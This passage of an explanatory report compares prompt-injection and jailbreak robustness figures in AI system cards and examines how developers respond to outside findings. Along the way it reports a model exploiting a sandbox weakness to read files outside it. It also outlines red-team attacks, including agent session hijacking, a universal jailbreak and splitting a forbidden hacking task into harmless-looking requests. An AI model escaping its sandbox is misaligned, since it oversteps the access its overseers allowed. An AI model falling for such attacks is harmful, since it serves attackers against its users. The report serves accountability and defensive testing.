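Customers get both models, so the combined rate is the right one for them. The separate rates are needed to tell whether Anthropic trained the newer model better, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them.

The ranking of Anthropic's models also depends on the test. Fable 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 5 on the contest attacks (1.0% versus 4.8% within 15 attempts) and against the stronger coding attacker (56.87% versus 90.93%), but worse against the weaker one (9.26% versus 2.68%). Without the filter, Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, did better than both models on the two coding tests. The card's summary mentions only the contest benchmark, on which Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model so far.

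Anthropic gives no margins of error for the attack rates, but its counts allow a rough estimate. The 0.1% figure comes from five successes in 7,124 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.02% to 0.16%, and it would be wider if attacks on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The 0% rate for web browsing comes from 1,100 attempts on only 110 tasks. If every attempt on a task gave the same result, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7%.

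Anthropic reports margins of error for a simpler test, in which users openly ask for something harmful. Fable 5.1 responded safely 94.67% of the time (± 0.73 points) through the programming interface with no instructions, and 99.53% of the time (± 0.08) in Anthropic's chat app, which adds its own safety instructions. Unsafe replies were about 11 times as common without those instructions. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and many of the failed replies discouraged drug use but included practical details. Still, the phone company rents its model through a programming interface, so it can't learn much about its own assistant from the chat app's score.

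Comparing cards from different months is harder still, because Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on and the contest benchmark has gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the models reason before answering. The September card corrects the mistake, but anyone who copied the figures for those runs from older cards will have the wrong ones.

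Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test. But when acting as an agent without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A model can therefore get better at ignoring instructions hidden by a third party while remaining too willing to help a hostile user. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November card for Fable 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection, as well as one on tests by UK AISI.

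### OpenAI, Google and Meta

The contest benchmark allows a limited comparison between companies. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Fable 5.1's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

The settings might explain part of the difference. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard classifiers and fallback to older models. As far as Anthropic knows, Gray Swan tested the rest through their public services, which may or may not have had similar protection. Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, didn't attempt the tasks that involve operating a screen, on which Fable 5.1 did worst (4.1%), so Qwen's overall score covers a different set of tasks. The company with the best results also published the chart, and Google didn't choose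 the settings for its model.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, has separate sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. But VentureBeat, a technology news site, noted that the card gave no figures for how jailbreak success rates rise as an attacker persists. Promptfoo, an outside company that makes testing tools, had found that its jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time in longer conversations.

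OpenAI has since released several more generations of models and reports on them in both full cards and shorter updates. Recent entries on its *Deployment safety* page include a card for GPT-6 Cyber, an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Customers have to check which version went through the attack tests, because a short addendum may rely on results from an earlier model.

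Some published safety figures can be mistaken for robustness results. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra got about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Those flags concern what the model did while working for OpenAI's own staff, with nobody trying to hijack it, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's attack rates.

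OpenAI described the safeguards on its GPT-5.6 models as "our most robust yet". Such descriptions don't help a buyer choose between companies, because they compare a product with the same company's earlier ones. Anthropic's praise for Fable 5.1 makes the same kind of comparison.

Companies also publish frameworks that explain how they intend to test models and decide on releases. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules on who decides. The phone company might learn from Meta's framework, for instance, how Meta plans to judge a risk, but not how often a doctored invoice fools its latest model. If a framework has no threshold, readers also can't use it to tell whether a model with an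 attack success rate of 9.2% passes.

### How much of the testing comes from outside?

Developers still run most of the tests they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations cited in 75 system cards for advanced models to the organisations that ran them. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations that the researchers could map. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same few organisations appeared in several developers' cards, and in some cases the developers funded them.

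These figures cover evaluations of every kind, so the outside share for attack tests could be higher or lower. They also depend on what developers and funders disclose, so a developer that commissioned an attack test but left it out of the card would look the same in this survey as a developer that never commissioned one.

Even a long list of outside testers may include little about what they found. One list in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) names at least nine outside organisations, including METR, UK AISI and Microsoft's red team, and describes what each tested. It also separates testers who may publish independently, after the company has reviewed their work, from those whose findings the company summarised itself. Readers of those summaries learn only what the company considered important.

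*FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, calls contractors second parties and reserves "third party" for evaluators who work independently of the company. By that definition, much of the outside testing in system cards isn't third-party testing. Anthropic's card, for example, describes the firms that attacked Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards as "contracted external testers". Contractors can do excellent work, but they don't normally choose what they test.

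### The Belfer Center's count of responses

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published a study on 18 November 2026 of what companies do with outside findings. Stephen Casper, who also led the paper on black-box access, and three colleagues collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings down:

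| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about advanced models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no documented response that was specific and proportionate | 154 (86.0%) |

A finding counted as adverse only if it was empirical and concerned a possible safety hazard that was credible under the developers' own published frameworks. This makes it harder for a company to object that the researchers used someone else's definition of a hazard. The researchers also set their criteria for significant risk in advance.

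Some of the other 909 findings may also have been serious. A serious flaw in an unnamed model would have been excluded because nobody could trace it to a company, and UK AISI often doesn't name the models it tests. Developers' frameworks also concentrate on severe harms, such as help with weapons, so a study of an assistant that pays doctored invoices might not have qualified, however bad the result.

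The team counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Of the 179 significant-risk findings, 25 led to such a response.

Governments also showed few signs of using the findings. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action. This fits the mostly voluntary arrangements in Britain and the United States.

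### What a missing response can mean

The team concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way outsiders can attribute and verify. A company can act without leaving such evidence, so it would be wrong to conclude that companies ignore 86% of serious findings.

Suppose a university team publishes a paper showing that the phone company's assistant pays out on 8% of doctored invoices. The company adds a payment check the next day and tells nobody. Under the Belfer definition, it has not responded, and announcing "improved payment security" without mentioning the paper would not change that. Describing a new defence in detail can help the next attacker, which is a good reason for silence, but the company could credit the university team without explaining how the check works.

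Confidential testing also hides how developers respond to findings. If a contractor finds a jailbreak before release and the developer blocks it, the public may never hear about the flaw or the fix. Counts based on published reports will therefore tend to miss some of the cases in which outside testing worked best.

But confidentiality can also hide adverse findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses exit clauses, which let a developer keep such findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. It adds that METR's risk report on four companies left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Findings that a developer suppressed and did nothing about don't appear among the 179, so the response rate for a complete list could be above or below 14%.

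In other cases, the developer may not have known about the flaw. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers never report the flaws they find because they lack legal protection and an established way to report them. Others tell only one developer, even if the flaw affects several. This matters for prompt injection because many attacks work on more than one company's models. Developers are less likely to have been unaware of the Belfer findings, which were all in published reports, but their staff could still have missed one in a university paper.

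The classification also leaves room for disagreement, mainly over which responses are proportionate. If an evaluator shows that a model can help with hacking, and the developer monitors accounts more closely instead of changing the model, readers might differ on whether that is enough. Timing matters too, because a company had less than four months to respond to a finding from August before the study came out.

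These doubts would reverse the result only if companies had dealt properly with at least 65 (42%) of the 154 findings that the researchers marked as lacking an adequate response. Adequate responses would then make up a majority of the 179 findings. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies can check it. A developer that has quietly fixed many problems could easily improve its score by publishing a list of the fixes.

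The 14% may also overstate the share of successful repairs. The definition requires a documented mitigation, but doesn't require anyone to test it afterwards. A company that blocked the exact prompts in a report and credited the testers could have a documented response to a flaw that was still easy to exploit with different wording.

Developers' frameworks cover dangerous capabilities as well as weak safeguards, so the 86% figure also doesn't measure how often companies leave robustness flaws unfixed. A finding that a model can write working attacks may call for restrictions on who can use it, whereas a broken safeguard needs repair. Separate counts for the two kinds of finding would be more useful to the phone company.

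### Repairs that developers have documented

Some outside tests have clearly led to changes. In September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a hijacking attack, the flaws could have let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

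Anthropic published a similar account the same month. Testers from the American and British institutes had found a universal jailbreak against its safeguards, and Anthropic said it had restructured them to address the whole class of attack instead of blocking the one example. This is the better repair because an attacker can usually reword a single blocked jailbreak.

Both accounts come from the developers, who can choose which repairs to publicise. They show that government testers with good access can get problems fixed quickly, but not how often this happens. The institutes also worked closely with the two companies, and a student with an equally serious finding might have waited much longer for an answer.

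The September card for Fable 5.1 contains a smaller example. An outside partner noticed that the model had exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment it was working in, to read files outside it. The partner investigated and found that the older Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and added measures of sandbox escapes to its automated audit. It also acknowledged that outside evaluators had caught behaviour that its own evaluations had missed.

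This improved the tests, but the card doesn't describe any resulting change to the model, so it probably wouldn't count as a mitigation in the Belfer study. The card also includes a review of its alignment section by another Claude model, which had access to many of Anthropic's internal messages. The review found the section accurate but noted that staff had grouped the sandbox incident with two similar observations that the card mentions only in aggregate. Even a detailed public account can leave out cases that would help readers judge whether an incident was isolated.

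Sometimes a developer decides that a finding requires no repair. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's contractors, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards and reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that each looked harmless. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, but only with help from a second, weaker model.

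Anthropic concluded that its policy allowed the requests and that weaker models could probably have done as much unaided. It may well be right, since a safeguard that refused every explanation of a software flaw would stop the model from helping people who fix them. But Anthropic wrote the policy, judged the breaches and published the conclusion itself. An independent reader of the transcripts could have assessed whether splitting up tasks is a weakness in the safeguards or an unavoidable consequence of letting the model do useful work.

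OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. If they are, a developer that receives a bad result should repair the safeguard, weaken its claim or explain why the evidence is wrong. Any of these can be reasonable, but readers can't judge the response unless the developer says which it chose.

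### What other industries require

The Belfer team compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently. With doctored invoices, the five mechanisms might work like this:

| Mechanism | What it could mean for a model that obeys doctored invoices |
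|---|---|
| Access | Testers get the current model, the filters around it and enough time to attack both |
| Response | The developer replies in writing by a fixed date |
| Remediation | It changes the model or a safeguard, or restricts the refund tool until it can |
| Verification | Somebody else checks that the repair works |
| Follow-up | Testers try again after the next update |

When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, sends a recommendation to the US transportation secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt it fully, adopt part of it or refuse. A similar rule for AI would have given Anthropic a formal way to reject the Trajectory Labs findings with reasons. It would also have reduced the uncertainty in the Belfer count, because readers could have distinguished a refusal from an unannounced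 fix.

The deadline would have to be shorter for AI. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days after the card for Fable 5.1, so an answer that took 90 days could have been about a model that customers had already replaced. It would make more sense to tie the duty to the safeguard or product line than to one version. The sandbox exploit worked on both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which illustrates why testers should also test older models.

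Verification is the easiest mechanism for AI developers to satisfy without fixing the underlying weakness, for instance by training the model to recognise the invoices from the original test. A retest therefore needs an attacker who can adapt to the fix, as well as honest invoices to check whether the model wrongly refuses them.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company document its corrective action and the reasons for it, then submit this record to the verifier and to a public body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would retest in proportion to the problem and check whether the fix had made anything else worse. The company and the oversight body would both receive the full report, including confidential details.

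A customer such as the phone company would receive the findings about how the model behaves in the customer's own service, but not the developer's trade secrets. Recurring kinds of failure would be shared anonymously. This would address many of the reasons for secrecy, but the public would still depend on the oversight body to notice a developer that never fixed anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* favours detailed public reports that include recommendations and the developer's response, so that readers can judge whether the planned action addresses the problem.

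Outside researchers also need a way to report the flaws they find. Longpre and Appel propose a standard reporting form and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected developer. This would be cheaper than a full inspection regime and could start without new laws, but someone would have to pay staff to separate serious reports from mistaken ones.

The comparison with other industries has limits. Unlike a car maker with a faulty brake, a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Food inspectors also have established tests for bacteria, while AI evaluators still disagree about what counts as a successful attack, and their automated graders often make mistakes. A law that required developers to repair every reported flaw would sometimes make them act on errors in the test. It would be safer to start by requiring developers to reply to findings,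 and to require repairs only when a second team has reproduced the finding.

The phone company doesn't have to wait for either. Its contract could require the supplier to answer any reproducible attack on the refund tool in writing within 14 days. The contract could also require a retest afterwards, using invoices the supplier hasn't seen. If the supplier missed the deadline, the company could switch off automatic refunds and have staff approve each refund until the retest was complete.
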